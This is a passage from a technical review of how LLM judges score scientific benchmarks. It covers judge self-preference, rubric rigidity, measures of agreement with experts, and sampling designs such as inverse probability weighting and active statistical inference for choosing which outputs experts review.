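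The same method gives a rough check on *BenchBench-Protocol*. When Claude Opus 5 replaced GPT-5.6 Terra as judge, Terra's score rose by 4.8 points and the scores of the seven models other than these two rose by 5.2 points on average, so Terra shows almost no self-preference. Claude Opus 5's own score rose by 10.6 points, about twice as much. Claude Opus 5 may score itself too high, or Terra may score it too low. K-Bench offers some support for the second explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same family as Terra, gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40 there, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. If Terra shares this tendency, Claude Opus 5's lead on *BenchBench-Protocol* is understated.

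*BenchBench-Cloning* used GPT-6 Astra as its judge, and Astra also scored highest, with 30.6% overall compared with 8.6% to 22.2% for the other seven systems. On the ten tasks with a judge, Astra scored the written plan only if the design passed the fixed checks. Of the plans that reached this stage, Astra failed 2 of its own 28 (7%) and 32 of the other systems' 114 (28%). This could mean that Astra favours its own style or that it writes better plans.

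Either way, this hardly affects first place. If Astra had failed its own plans as often as it failed other systems' plans, its overall score would drop to about 29%. Even if it had failed all 28 of its own plans, it would still score 22.6%, just ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol at 22.2%. The simulator scores 50 of the 65 tasks without any judge, which limits the effect of a biased judge. The ranking of the lower systems is less certain, since several are only one or two points apart.

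The simplest remedy is to use a judge that isn't one of the models being evaluated. Brueckner and colleagues recommend either this or adding enough neutral judges to outvote those being evaluated. Even a neutral judge may not clearly separate closely matched models. Qwen3.8-max, the only neutral judge in K-Bench, scored Claude Opus 5 just 0.09 points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Good answers that the rubric did not foresee

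A model answering the yeast question might recommend ten flasks of 50 mL, which would also give the yeast enough air. A judge that follows the criterion literally would give 0 because no flask holds 2 litres. If the criterion asked for enough air and offered the 2-litre flask as an example, the answer could get full marks. Experts therefore have to state the purpose of a step in the criteria, as well as the usual way to achieve it.

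A sample task in *LifeSciBench* shows how hard it is to get a rubric right, even after several reviews. The model gets data from a cervical cancer sample and must recommend "the 1–2 most promising targeted therapies", which are drugs aimed at a particular molecule on the cancer cells. The rubric awards points for identifying five such molecules and more points for measurements of each. OpenAI shows the measurement points for only one molecule, but if the other four carry the same number, the rubric totals exactly 100.

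An answer that discussed only the two molecules the rubric favours, and got everything else right, would score 73, just above the pass mark of 70. An answer that discussed only one, which the question allows, would score at most 53 and fail. A thorough scientist would probably compare several candidates before choosing, and OpenAI argues that an answer can be incomplete if it leaves out an important point the question didn't ask for. But the rubric then partly measures whether the answer happens to include as much detail as the expert wanted.

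Another sample rubric, for a critique of a DNA study, gives 10 of its 68 points for recommending one particular quality-control method. A response that spotted the problem but suggested a different remedy would lose those points.

Rubrics taken from real work have a related weakness. *BenchBench-Protocol* bases a good answer on the change one scientist made, but another competent scientist might have solved the problem differently. Its reviewers should have removed rubrics that were too narrow. Still, Benchling found that models did worse when a task called for an expert's sense of the "best" or "most likely" approach. Models may lack this sense, or they may have lost some points for reasonable choices that the rubric didn't include.

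The designers have tried several ways around the problem:

- **Checking the result.** The simulator in *BenchBench-Cloning* carries out the model's protocol virtually and passes it if it ends with one isolated product that matches the target DNA. Any route will do. *LABBench2* does something similar for PCR by running the reaction virtually with the short DNA pieces the model designed. This only works where a program can predict the outcome, and Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator can't capture every variation in a real laboratory.
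- **Asking an open question.** Some LABBench2 tasks give the model a study that an expert panel left out of a review and ask why. Its developers chose this format because checklists can't anticipate every flaw in a study. But the panel's stated reason is still the reference answer, so a model that finds a different, equally serious flaw may get no credit.
- **Using one general rubric.** K-Bench scores every task on the same eight qualities, such as scientific accuracy and honesty, because it takes its tasks from live user requests and can't write criteria for each in advance. The judge then has to know the science itself, and accuracy was the quality on which the three judges' scores differed most, by an average of 1.47 points out of ten.

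## Measuring how well automated scores agree with experts

To check an automated grader against experts, as OpenAI did for *LifeSciBench*, researchers need a measure of how well the two sets of marks agree. The choice matters because two raters can disagree about every output by one measure and agree perfectly by another.

### Four ways to compare two sets of marks

*Raw agreement* is the share of outputs that both raters mark the same way. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance. If 90% of the outputs in a benchmark are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time.

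*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Let p_o be the raw agreement. Let p_e be the agreement the two raters would reach by chance if each gave out the same number of passes and fails as before, but to outputs picked at random. Then:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and below 0 means worse than chance. For the judge that passes everything, p_e is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as p_o, so kappa is 0.

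Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. On graded scales, researchers often use *quadratically weighted kappa* instead, which squares the gap between the two marks. A gap of four then counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

*Spearman correlation* ignores the marks themselves and compares the order in which the raters put the outputs. If d is the difference between an output's two ranks, and n outputs have no ties, then:

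rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

When outputs tie, as they often do on a five-point scale, each gets the average of the tied ranks, and the calculation is an ordinary correlation between the ranks.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It resembles weighted kappa, but it also works with more than two raters and with missing marks.

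Suppose an expert gives four paragraphs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an LLM judge gives the same paragraphs 2, 3, 4 and 5. The measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, with squared gaps | 0.71 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 |

This judge always scores one mark higher than the expert, so it would be a good choice for ranking the paragraphs. It would be a poor choice for counting how many deserve at least a 4, because it would count two where the expert counts one.

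Spearman correlation also fails when a scorer gives every output the same score, because there is no ranking to compare. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), a study of general question answering, has undefined correlations for some samples. No answer in those samples matched the reference word for word, so exact match scored them all 0.

### Kappa on a real audit

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can keep track of a long data analysis, with 2,225 questions in 68 sessions. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decides whether each answer is consistent with the reference answer. To check the judge, the researchers drew a sample of 450 answers, split equally across the five tested models and six subject areas. Three people marked 150 answers each. They saw the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the judge's verdict.

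| | Person: incorrect | Person: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect | 212 | 9 | 221 |
| Judge: correct | 22 | 207 | 229 |
| Total | 234 | 216 | 450 |

The judge and the people agreed on 212 + 207 = 419 answers, so p_o is 419/450 = 0.931. The chance that both would call an answer correct is (229/450) × (216/450) = 0.244, and the chance that both would call it incorrect is (221/450) × (234/450) = 0.255. Together these make a p_e of 0.500, so:

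kappa = (0.931 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) = 0.86

Xu and colleagues write that the sample had 225 answers for each of the judge's verdicts, but the rows of their table add up to 221 and 229. Kappa is 0.86 with either set of counts.

Neither agreement nor kappa shows whether the judge's errors make its score too high or too low. The judge passed 22 wrong answers and failed 9 right ones, so it marked 50.9% of answers correct, while the human graders marked 48.0% correct. If all 31 errors had been wrong answers that the judge passed, agreement would still be 93% and kappa would still be 0.86, but the judge's score would be 6.9 points too high instead of 2.9.

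Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers in the sample. Xu and colleagues deliberately balanced their sample, so its error rates need reweighting before they apply to the whole benchmark. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, marked a set in which only 10% of the answers were correct, close to GPT-5.4's score of 10.5% on the sports questions. Raw agreement would barely change, at 91%, but kappa would fall to 0.64. The judge would also inflate the score from 10% to about 18%, and a lenient judge would similarly inflate low scores on BioLP-bench.

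The 0.86 agreement is probably near the top of what to expect, because most LongDS-Bench answers are numbers or ranked lists, which are much easier to compare with a reference answer than a paragraph on a drug's effect. Only one person read each answer, so the audit can't show how often two people would have agreed.

Another check from the same paper suggests that reviewers should not see the machine's verdict. Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sort 3,207 wrong answers by type of mistake. People who labelled 200 of these cases without seeing Codex's labels agreed with it 81.5% of the time (kappa 0.75). For another 200, they saw Codex's label and its supporting evidence and only had to accept or correct the label. Agreement rose to 89.0% (kappa 0.87), even though this set deliberately included borderline cases, which should have lowered it. Checking a label is easier than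 choosing one, but people may also tend to go along with a label they have already seen.

### Judges on BioASQ's paragraph answers

BioASQ is good for testing LLM judges because it already has expert marks for thousands of paragraphs. In *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation*, Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on it, which are now several generations old. For privacy reasons, they had only the expert marks on their own team's submissions. They used the 2020 submissions for training and development, and tested the scorers on one submission per batch from 2021 and 2022.

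Each batch had about 100 paragraphs. The judge was given the question, the reference answers and the paragraph, and marked the paragraph from 1 to 5 on each of BioASQ's four criteria. Hijazi and colleagues ran the judge three times on every batch, averaged the marks, calculated their correlation with the experts' marks within each batch, and then averaged the correlations over the batches. The table shows the Spearman correlations, and the last column is for the average of the precision and recall marks.

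| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Readability | Repetition | Precision and recall combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5, basic prompt | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, given other scores | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

With a basic prompt, GPT-3.5 was hardly better than counting shared word pairs. Asking it to explain its marks or showing it six marked examples did not help. It improved a lot after fine-tuning (further training) on expert marks from 2020. GPT-4 did about as well when its prompt included the fine-tuned model's marks, a count of repeated words and a readability formula. In a separate test, GPT-4 ranked two systems' answers to the same question and was right 61% of the time (kappa 0.31), compared with about 50% for guessing.

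The design probably makes these correlations lower than they would be across a whole competition. All the paragraphs in a batch came from one submission, so the study doesn't show whether a judge could rank BioASQ's competing systems. Hijazi and colleagues also describe their submissions as middling to good, so the judge had to tell good answers from slightly better ones. Different experts mark different questions, so some of the variation may come from how strict each expert is, which no judge could predict from the text.

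Later studies of other biomedical answers report much higher figures. In *BiomedSQL* (2025), models answer questions by querying biomedical databases. GPT-4o and one domain expert marked the same 100 answers, and their marks had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. But the answers were chosen from many models and setups to cover a wide range of failures, and answers that differ greatly in quality are easier to rank. GPT-4o's prompt was also based on a rubric that a domain expert had used to mark earlier answers. Both factors, as well as the use of a newer judge, could help explain why 0.89 is so much higher than 0.51.

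Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, give a broader picture. They reviewed 134 studies, published up to February 2026, that used LLM judges on medical tasks, and compared the results of those that reported one of three common measures against experts:

| Measure | Studies compared | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
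| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The rows cover different studies and tasks, so the medians can't be compared. Each row covers at most a tenth of the studies, and teams whose judges did badly may be less likely to publish a figure. Judges tended to do better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria, such as checking facts in a hospital record, than on open-ended ones, such as rating counselling.

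How a study defines agreement with experts can matter as much as the judge it uses. In one study in the review, a judge's marks matched those of at least one expert 83% of the time, but those of the majority only 51% of the time.

### What an overall figure can hide

Average agreement with experts can hide large differences between the qualities being scored. The clearest measurement of this comes from outside the sciences, in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). The study used 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, three LLMs and crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) rated the supporters' replies on 21 dimensions.

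Across the 21 dimensions, the median weighted kappa was 0.60 between the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the experts, and 0.58 between one expert and another. Northwestern University, where several of the researchers work, announced in February 2026 that AI models can judge empathy "almost as well as human experts". But the judge's kappa on single dimensions ranged from 0.17 to 0.86:

| Dimension | Between pairs of experts | Judge against experts |
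|---|---|---|
| Encourages the other person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Makes the other person feel understood | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Uses clear language | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Stays relevant | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Dismisses the other person's emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 |

The judge did well on dimensions with visible signs in the text, such as asking a question. It did worst on dismissing emotions, which the median does not show and which is probably the failure someone checking a support chatbot would most want to catch.

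The comparison in the table also slightly favours the judge. Kumar and colleagues compared the judge with the median of the three experts' marks, which reduces the effect of one unusual mark, but compared the experts with each other in pairs. A judge exactly as reliable as one expert would therefore tend to get a slightly higher agreement score than the experts.

Converting a graded scale into pass and fail can change the measured agreement again. On one of the seven-point scales, the F1 score between an expert and the crowdworkers ranged from 45% to 94.7%, depending only on where the researchers set the cutoff. This matters for benchmarks such as *LifeSciBench*, which report the share of outputs above a pass mark, because scorers can agree well on points and still disagree on which outputs pass.

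An automated judge can also give almost every entry the same mark. In MultiClinSum-2, the 2026 clinical summarisation task at BioASQ, the organisers used EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, a small open model, to rate the summaries. Nentidis and colleagues list 25 leading entries in 14 languages, whose average completeness ranges from 0.42 to 0.98 but whose average fluency ranges only from 0.68 to 0.71. The judge may have given a fluency mark of about 0.7 regardless of the text. The summaries may instead have been equally fluent, since most current models write grammatical text, but then it is odd that none got a higher mark.

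A comparison with clinicians' marks would settle the question, but Nentidis and colleagues don't describe one in their account of the task. The fluency scores therefore can't help anyone choose between these systems.

Benchmark makers can catch near-constant marks without experts. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose checks to run on a judge before experts get involved, and demonstrate them on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. An early check flags marks that are missing, off the scale, duplicated or constant. Others compare the judges with each other and test whether any judge favours its own family of models. DeShong and colleagues stress that judges can agree and all be wrong, for example because they share a bias. Only experts who mark the outputs independently can rule that out, and no expert had yet marked the dental answers.

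### Can high agreement replace the experts?

When automated scores agree well with experts on a sample, many teams score everything else without experts. *BiomedSQL* cites its correlation of 0.89 to justify trusting the LLM-based scores throughout the paper. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exam questions, goes further and calls its judge "a statistically justified replacement for open questions".

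LEXam usefully tests whether a panel of LLM judges agrees with legal experts as well as the experts agree with each other. Three experts and the panel scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. The experts differed by about two points on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. LEXam then left out one expert at a time and compared that expert's scores and the panel's scores with the average of the other two experts. The panel was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers, depending on which expert was left out. On this evidence, someone who already has two experts would get a better third opinion from the LLM panel than from another lawyer.

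The test is fair but limited, because a panel combines several judgements and so makes fewer random errors than one person. It also measures closeness to the average expert, and an average can hide rare, serious mistakes. Where experts agree poorly with each other, matching them is a weak standard. Expert agreement may differ between law exams and science benchmarks, so the standard for a judge of BioASQ's paragraphs would be the agreement among BioASQ's own experts.

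A second argument is that the realistic alternative to an LLM is often a non-expert. In the empathy study, the median weighted kappa with experts was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.60 for the LLM. A team that can't afford experts may get closer to expert scores with an LLM than with untrained people, such as the developers who stood in for teaching consultants in the study by Szymanski and colleagues.

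Replacing experts with an automated judge is also easier to defend when a benchmark only needs to rank systems. A judge that scores every system one point too high doesn't change the ranking, and errors on individual answers partly cancel out over hundreds of questions. In *Continually Self-Improving Language Models for Bariatric Surgery Question–Answering* (2025), experts and an LLM judge rated several systems that answer questions about weight-loss surgery. Their scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.94, and both put the same systems at the top and bottom.

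A judge's ranking can correlate highly with the experts' ranking even if the judge misorders the top systems. Suppose a judge ranks ten systems and gets the bottom seven right but reverses the top three. The sum of d² is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, so rho is 1 − 48/990 = 0.95. Among the top three, rho is −1, and the judge has put the best system third. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on using LLMs to evaluate search systems, also notes that adding more systems of varied quality raises the correlation even if the judge can't separate the leaders. It cites work by Clarke and Dietz in which LLM judgements failed to identify the best systems reliably. In K-Bench, too, the three judges broadly agreed on the order of the models but not on the winner.

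In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), Jane Paik Kim, a psychiatry researcher at Stanford University, objects to replacing experts with LLM judges because their scores agree. Kim accepts that this may be good enough when little is at stake, but not for monitoring clinical quality or auditing the safety of mental health tools. One objection is that agreement varies between types of output, and Kim cites the range of 0.17 to 0.86 in the empathy study. The others concern what a judge measures and how many outputs the experts read.

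An automated judge can agree closely with experts while marking a different quality. Suppose a judge rewards laboratory protocols for being detailed. If one model's detailed protocols are usually its better ones, the judge will agree well with the experts. But if a new model writes long, precise protocols with the wrong temperatures, the judge will still give them high marks. The original sample wouldn't have revealed this problem, because its detailed protocols were usually also the correct ones.

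Li and colleagues report that automated judges have rewarded fluent text that was factually wrong and mistaken neat organisation for completeness. In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78 against human annotators, but kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers deliberately altered the concepts. Testing only the unaltered concepts would have made the judge seem reliable.

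Experts may also score something other than what a benchmark is meant to measure. For some conversations in the empathy study, the people who received the replies also rated them. Crowdworkers' ratings were closer than experts' to the recipients' on six of the nine dimensions, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers and recipients may simply both have been generous. Still, a judge that agrees with experts on whether a reply made someone feel understood may not agree with the person who received it.

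Kim also objects that teams rarely justify their sample sizes. With LongDS-Bench's 450 answers, the 95% confidence interval for raw agreement runs from about 90% to 95%. If a judge agreed with experts on 46 of 50 outputs, the interval would run from about 81% to 97%, too wide to distinguish an excellent judge from a mediocre one. Small samples are even less reliable for finding rare errors. If a judge makes a dangerous kind of mistake on 1% of outputs, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it.

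DeShong and colleagues propose to keep a judge if its agreement with experts is not distinguishable from the agreement between experts. They acknowledge, for a similar check between judges, that finding no difference isn't evidence that the judges are equivalent. Under such a rule, a poor judge passes more easily when the sample is small, because the confidence interval is wide and a real difference is harder to detect. A stricter rule would set a margin in advance, for example a kappa no more than 0.05 below the experts' own, and accept the judge only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

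Even a carefully chosen sample is mostly wasted if it is used only to approve the judge. Kim notes that teams usually discard the expert marks once the judge has passed and report only the judge's scores. The LongDS-Bench audit found that the judge scored outputs about three points too high on the sample, and the same 450 marks can be used to correct its scores. Kim therefore treats the experts' marks as the quantity to estimate and uses the judge's scores as cheap additional evidence about the outputs that no expert has read.

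## Choosing which outputs the experts review

Expert marks can correct an automated judge's scores only if the outputs the experts review represent the ones they don't. Which outputs they should review depends on what the reviews are for.

To estimate a system's average quality, experts need to review a sample that resembles the full set of outputs, or one whose differences from the full set can be corrected for by calculation. To find errors, such as dangerous protocols, they should review the outputs that look suspicious. To repair reference answers, it is best to review outputs that disagree with the reference.

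Xu and colleagues used the last approach while building LongDS-Bench. They had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, answer the questions, compared its answers with the reference answers, and inspected only the mismatches. They found ambiguous wording, missing information and faulty reference code. Checking mismatches was a good way to find faults, but the share of faulty references among them is a poor guide to the share in the whole benchmark. The method could also miss faults, because Codex had drafted most of the tasks. If it made the same mistake in a reference answer and in its later answer, there was no mismatch to inspect.

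### Random and stratified samples

For a simple random sample, a program picks outputs from the full list, giving each the same chance of selection. This chance is the output's *sampling probability*, which the benchmark's makers fix in advance. If experts accept 82 of 100 randomly chosen outputs, the best estimate of the acceptance rate for the full set is 82%. This estimate needs no weighting and doesn't depend on the automated judge's accuracy.

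The weakness, as noted above, is that a small random sample often contains no examples of a rare error.

A stratified sample divides the outputs into groups, such as topics, difficulty levels or the systems under test, and draws at random within each. This ensures that experts read enough outputs from each group to assess it. If the aim is to compare systems, experts can read every system's answers to the same questions, so that no system is judged on harder questions than another. With five systems and 100 reviews, however, this covers only 20 questions, so the result depends more on which 20 are chosen.

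Reviewing the same number of outputs from groups of different sizes distorts a plain average over the sample. The LongDS-Bench audit took 75 outputs from each of six subject areas. Sports has 3 of the benchmark's 68 sessions and geoscience has 19, but each supplied a sixth of the sample, so a plain average gives sports almost four times the weight it has in the benchmark. Averaging within each subject and then weighting each subject by its share of the benchmark corrects this. BioASQ's planned sample, with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, would have needed the same correction.

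### Balancing the sample by the judge's verdict

If a judge passes 95% of outputs, a random sample of 100 will contain about five that it failed, too few to show how often it fails good answers. Many audits therefore take about equal numbers of passed and failed outputs, which gives a good view of both wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers. But the share of good answers in such a sample depends largely on the mix the designers chose.

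In the LongDS-Bench audit, the human graders accepted 207 of the 229 outputs that the judge had passed (90.4%) and 9 of the 221 that it had failed (4.1%). Overall they accepted 216 of 450, or 48%. To estimate the share they would accept in the full set, one has to weight the two rates by the judge's actual pass rate:

| Judge's pass rate on all outputs | Calculation | Estimated human pass rate | Raw rate in the audit |
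|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 × 0.904 + 0.20 × 0.041 | 73% | 48% |
| 41% | 0.41 × 0.904 + 0.59 × 0.041 | 39% | 48% |
| 20% | 0.20 × 0.904 + 0.80 × 0.041 | 21% | 48% |

The middle row is closest to the real case, because the five models' scores on LongDS-Bench average 41%. The other two rows show how wrong the raw figure could have been if the judge had scored the full set more generously or more strictly.

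This calculation is valid only for the set of outputs the sample came from, so a team can't apply it to a different benchmark. Like kappa, the 90.4% depends on the mix of correct and incorrect answers. It would fall to about half in a set where only 10% of the answers were correct.

### Reviewing everything suspicious and some of the rest

Benchmark developers often want both to find errors and to estimate an average. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and a judge flags 50 of them as suspicious. Experts read all 50, plus a random tenth (95) of the other 950. They find 25 errors among the flagged outputs and 2 in the random sample.

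The raw error rate of 27/145 = 18.6% is far too high because suspicious outputs are overrepresented in the sample. Each unflagged output that the experts read represents ten unflagged outputs, so the 2 errors found among them represent about 20. Adding the 25 errors found in flagged outputs gives an estimated 45 errors in 1,000 outputs, or 4.5%.

This is *inverse probability weighting*, which Kim traces to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. Each expert mark is divided by the output's sampling probability:

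estimated average = (1/N) × sum over reviewed outputs of (expert mark / sampling probability)

Here N is the total number of outputs, reviewed or not. The method works because an output with a sampling probability of 0.1 counts ten times when it is sampled, so its average contribution over many possible samples is its own mark.

Evaluators have to know the sampling probabilities to compute the weights. If the experts had read one in twenty of the unflagged outputs, the two errors would represent 40 errors and the estimate would be 6.5%. Convenience samples, such as the outputs that an expert found interesting or had time for, can't be weighted this way because nobody knows how likely each output was to be picked.

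Every output must also have a nonzero chance of expert review. If the experts had read only the flagged outputs, they would have found 25 errors and missed the other 20. The team could then have said that at least 2.5% of outputs were wrong, but not how many more were.

Weighting means that a few outputs can have a large effect on the estimate. One more error among the 95 unflagged outputs would raise it by a percentage point. The 95% confidence interval for 2 errors in 95 runs from about 0.3% to 7.4%, which puts the overall rate between just under 3% and about 9.5%. The design is still more precise than a simple random sample of 145 outputs. If the true rate is 4.5%, that sample would contain only six or seven errors, and its standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points instead of 1.3.

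### Sending on outputs where judges disagree or are unsure

A team can run several judges and send experts the outputs on which the judges disagree, instead of relying on one judge's flags. DeShong and colleagues had five judges check 400 answers from their dental coaching models for invented facts. The judges flagged between 16 and 121 answers each. For 67 answers, exactly one judge raised a flag, and in 39 of these cases it was GPT-6.1 Sol. DeShong and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol caught inventions that the others missed or flagged answers that had none, so they plan to include these answers in the expert review. Having experts read the 67 answers would probably settle the question.

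Experts who review only the outputs on which automated judges disagree never see the mistakes that all the judges share. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) discusses this problem for a cascade of two judges, in which a stronger model re-scores an output when the first judge's confidence is below a threshold. The errors of different language models are substantially correlated, and the cascade can't correct an error that both judges make. Replacing the stronger model with an expert would help with the outputs that reach the expert, but not with those on which the first judge was confidently wrong.

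Rules based on a judge's confidence also depend on the judge being wrong less often when it is confident than when it is hesitant. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) identifies this as a key assumption behind earlier methods with confidence thresholds. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested this assumption with 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known probabilities. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would turn out, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities, and ranges from 0 to 2.

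| What the description revealed about the die | Judge's error | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| A weak hint | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| The direction of the bias | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong information | 0.007 | 14.8 |

A rule that sent low-confidence cases to experts would have sent the dice for which the judge had strong information, which needed no review, and skipped those for which it had none. A judge's stated confidence may therefore be a poor way to choose outputs for review, although this result comes from a single model on an artificial task.

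Lail also points out that a judge can be uncertain because it lacks information about what experts would say or because the experts would in fact disagree. An expert mark reduces the first kind of uncertainty, but it changes little when experts are evenly split on, for example, whether a protocol is detailed enough. Lail estimated the two kinds separately on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people according to whether one sentence follows from the other. When a tenth of the pairs received extra labels, choosing them by their estimated uncertainty of the first kind removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing them by total uncertainty.

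But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, which is about as good and needs no model. Lail attributes the tie to the judge being about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs. Most benchmarks start with no expert labels, so at first the simple rule can't choose between outputs either.

### Active statistical inference

If experts review only the uncertain outputs, the others have no chance of being reviewed, which rules out an estimate of the average score across all outputs. Active statistical inference (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) avoids this by giving every output some chance of review and uncertain outputs a higher chance.

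For pass/fail marks, let p be the probability that the judge gives to a pass. The uncertainty is:

u = 2 × min(p, 1 − p)

A judge that is 60% sure has an uncertainty of 0.8, and one that is 90% sure has 0.2. The sampling probability is proportional to u, scaled so that the expected number of reviews fits the budget:

sampling probability = budget × u / (sum of u over all outputs)

A random draw then decides, output by output, whether an expert reads it. The estimate starts from the judge's marks and corrects them using the reviewed outputs:

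estimate = (1/N) × [sum of all judge marks + sum over reviewed outputs of (expert mark − judge mark) / sampling probability]

Suppose a judge marks 1,000 outputs and passes 700 of them. It is 60% sure about 200 outputs and 90% sure about 800, and the budget is 100 reviews. The sampling probabilities are 0.25 and 0.0625, so experts read about 50 outputs from each group. Here is an invented result:

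| Group | Reviewed | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Net correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 60% sure | 50 | 12 | 8 | −4 / 0.25 = −16 |
| Judge 90% sure | 50 | 4 | 1 | −3 / 0.0625 = −48 |

The corrected number of good outputs is 700 − 16 − 48 = 636, so the estimate is 63.6% instead of the judge's 70%. On average over many samples, the corrections add up to the judge's true net error, so even a poor judge doesn't bias the estimate, though it does widen the confidence interval.

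Very small sampling probabilities can produce very large corrections. If the judge were 99.9% sure about one output, its sampling probability would be about 0.0006. Experts would almost never read it, but if they did and disagreed with the judge, the correction would be about 1,600 outputs, more than the whole benchmark contains. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the rule with uniform sampling, in which every output has the same probability. With an equal mix, this output's probability rises to about 0.05 and the largest possible correction falls to about 20 outputs.

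Mixing also helps because the formula for u varies the review probabilities too much. Zrnic and Candès show that the ideal probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the judge's error, which for pass/fail marks is the square root of the chance that the judge is wrong. If the judge is four times as likely to be wrong about one output as about another, that output should be twice as likely to be reviewed, but the formula for u makes it four times as likely. In the example, if the judge is wrong as often as its confidence implies, 100 reviews chosen by the unmixed rule give exactly the same precision as 100 random ones, and 100 chosen by the equal mix give the precision of about 111. The gains are much larger if the judge's confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones more sharply. If it were wrong on only 1% of the outputs it was more sure about, 100 reviews chosen with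 the best probabilities would give the precision of about 206 random ones.

Zrnic and Candès report that they needed more than 80% fewer labels in some experiments on survey, census and protein data, compared with a method that doesn't use the model's predictions. Some of that reduction comes from using the predictions at all, and would also be possible if the outputs to label were chosen at random.

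Later work has mostly tried to protect the method against bad uncertainty scores. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a model they had deliberately trained on few examples. Its uncertainty scores were poor, and active sampling did worse than uniform sampling. They then used estimates of the model's errors to choose the mix of active and uniform sampling with the lowest expected variance, which did better than either method alone. With large samples and good error estimates, the best mix is never worse than either method. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) also call the original method brittle when uncertainty scores are noisy, and learn the sampling rule from data instead.

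More elaborate selection doesn't always work better. The method in *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, 2026) chooses each item to label from all the remaining items, and can update its predictions after each label. Across eight datasets, it was more efficient than labeling in a fixed order in the vast majority of tests. But Wu also found settings where it did worse than simpler methods such as uniform sampling. A team with no earlier expert marks can't tell whether the extra adaptivity will help, so a largely uniform rule is the safer start.

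### Clustering similar outputs

Some outputs, such as the apparently identical paragraphs in BioASQ's 2023 results, are so alike that reading them all wastes time. A program can turn each output into a vector that represents its meaning and group those whose vectors are close. The experts then read one or two outputs from each group. Kim cites a 2025 study by Unell and colleagues in which choosing items this way gave a more accurate estimate of the agreement between human and LLM judges.

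The usual weights apply, so if experts read 2 outputs from a cluster of 40, each counts as 20. The program also has to pick the outputs at random. If it took the most typical output from each cluster, the others would have no chance of selection, and many of the errors are probably in the unusual ones.

Clustering works badly when a small difference in wording decides whether an answer is right. Two yeast protocols that differ only in incubating at 30 °C or 60 °C would almost certainly fall in the same cluster, although 60 °C kills the yeast. If an expert reviewed only the 30 °C protocol, their approval would be applied to both. Clustering is therefore better for spreading reviews across different kinds of answer than for deciding which answers to skip.

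### Pooling and the systems that came later

Tests of search systems have too many items to sample in any of these ways. TREC-8, a collection that the Text REtrieval Conference built in 1999, has about 525,000 documents and 50 search topics, which makes 26 million pairs to judge. Very few documents are relevant to any one topic, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of irrelevant ones.

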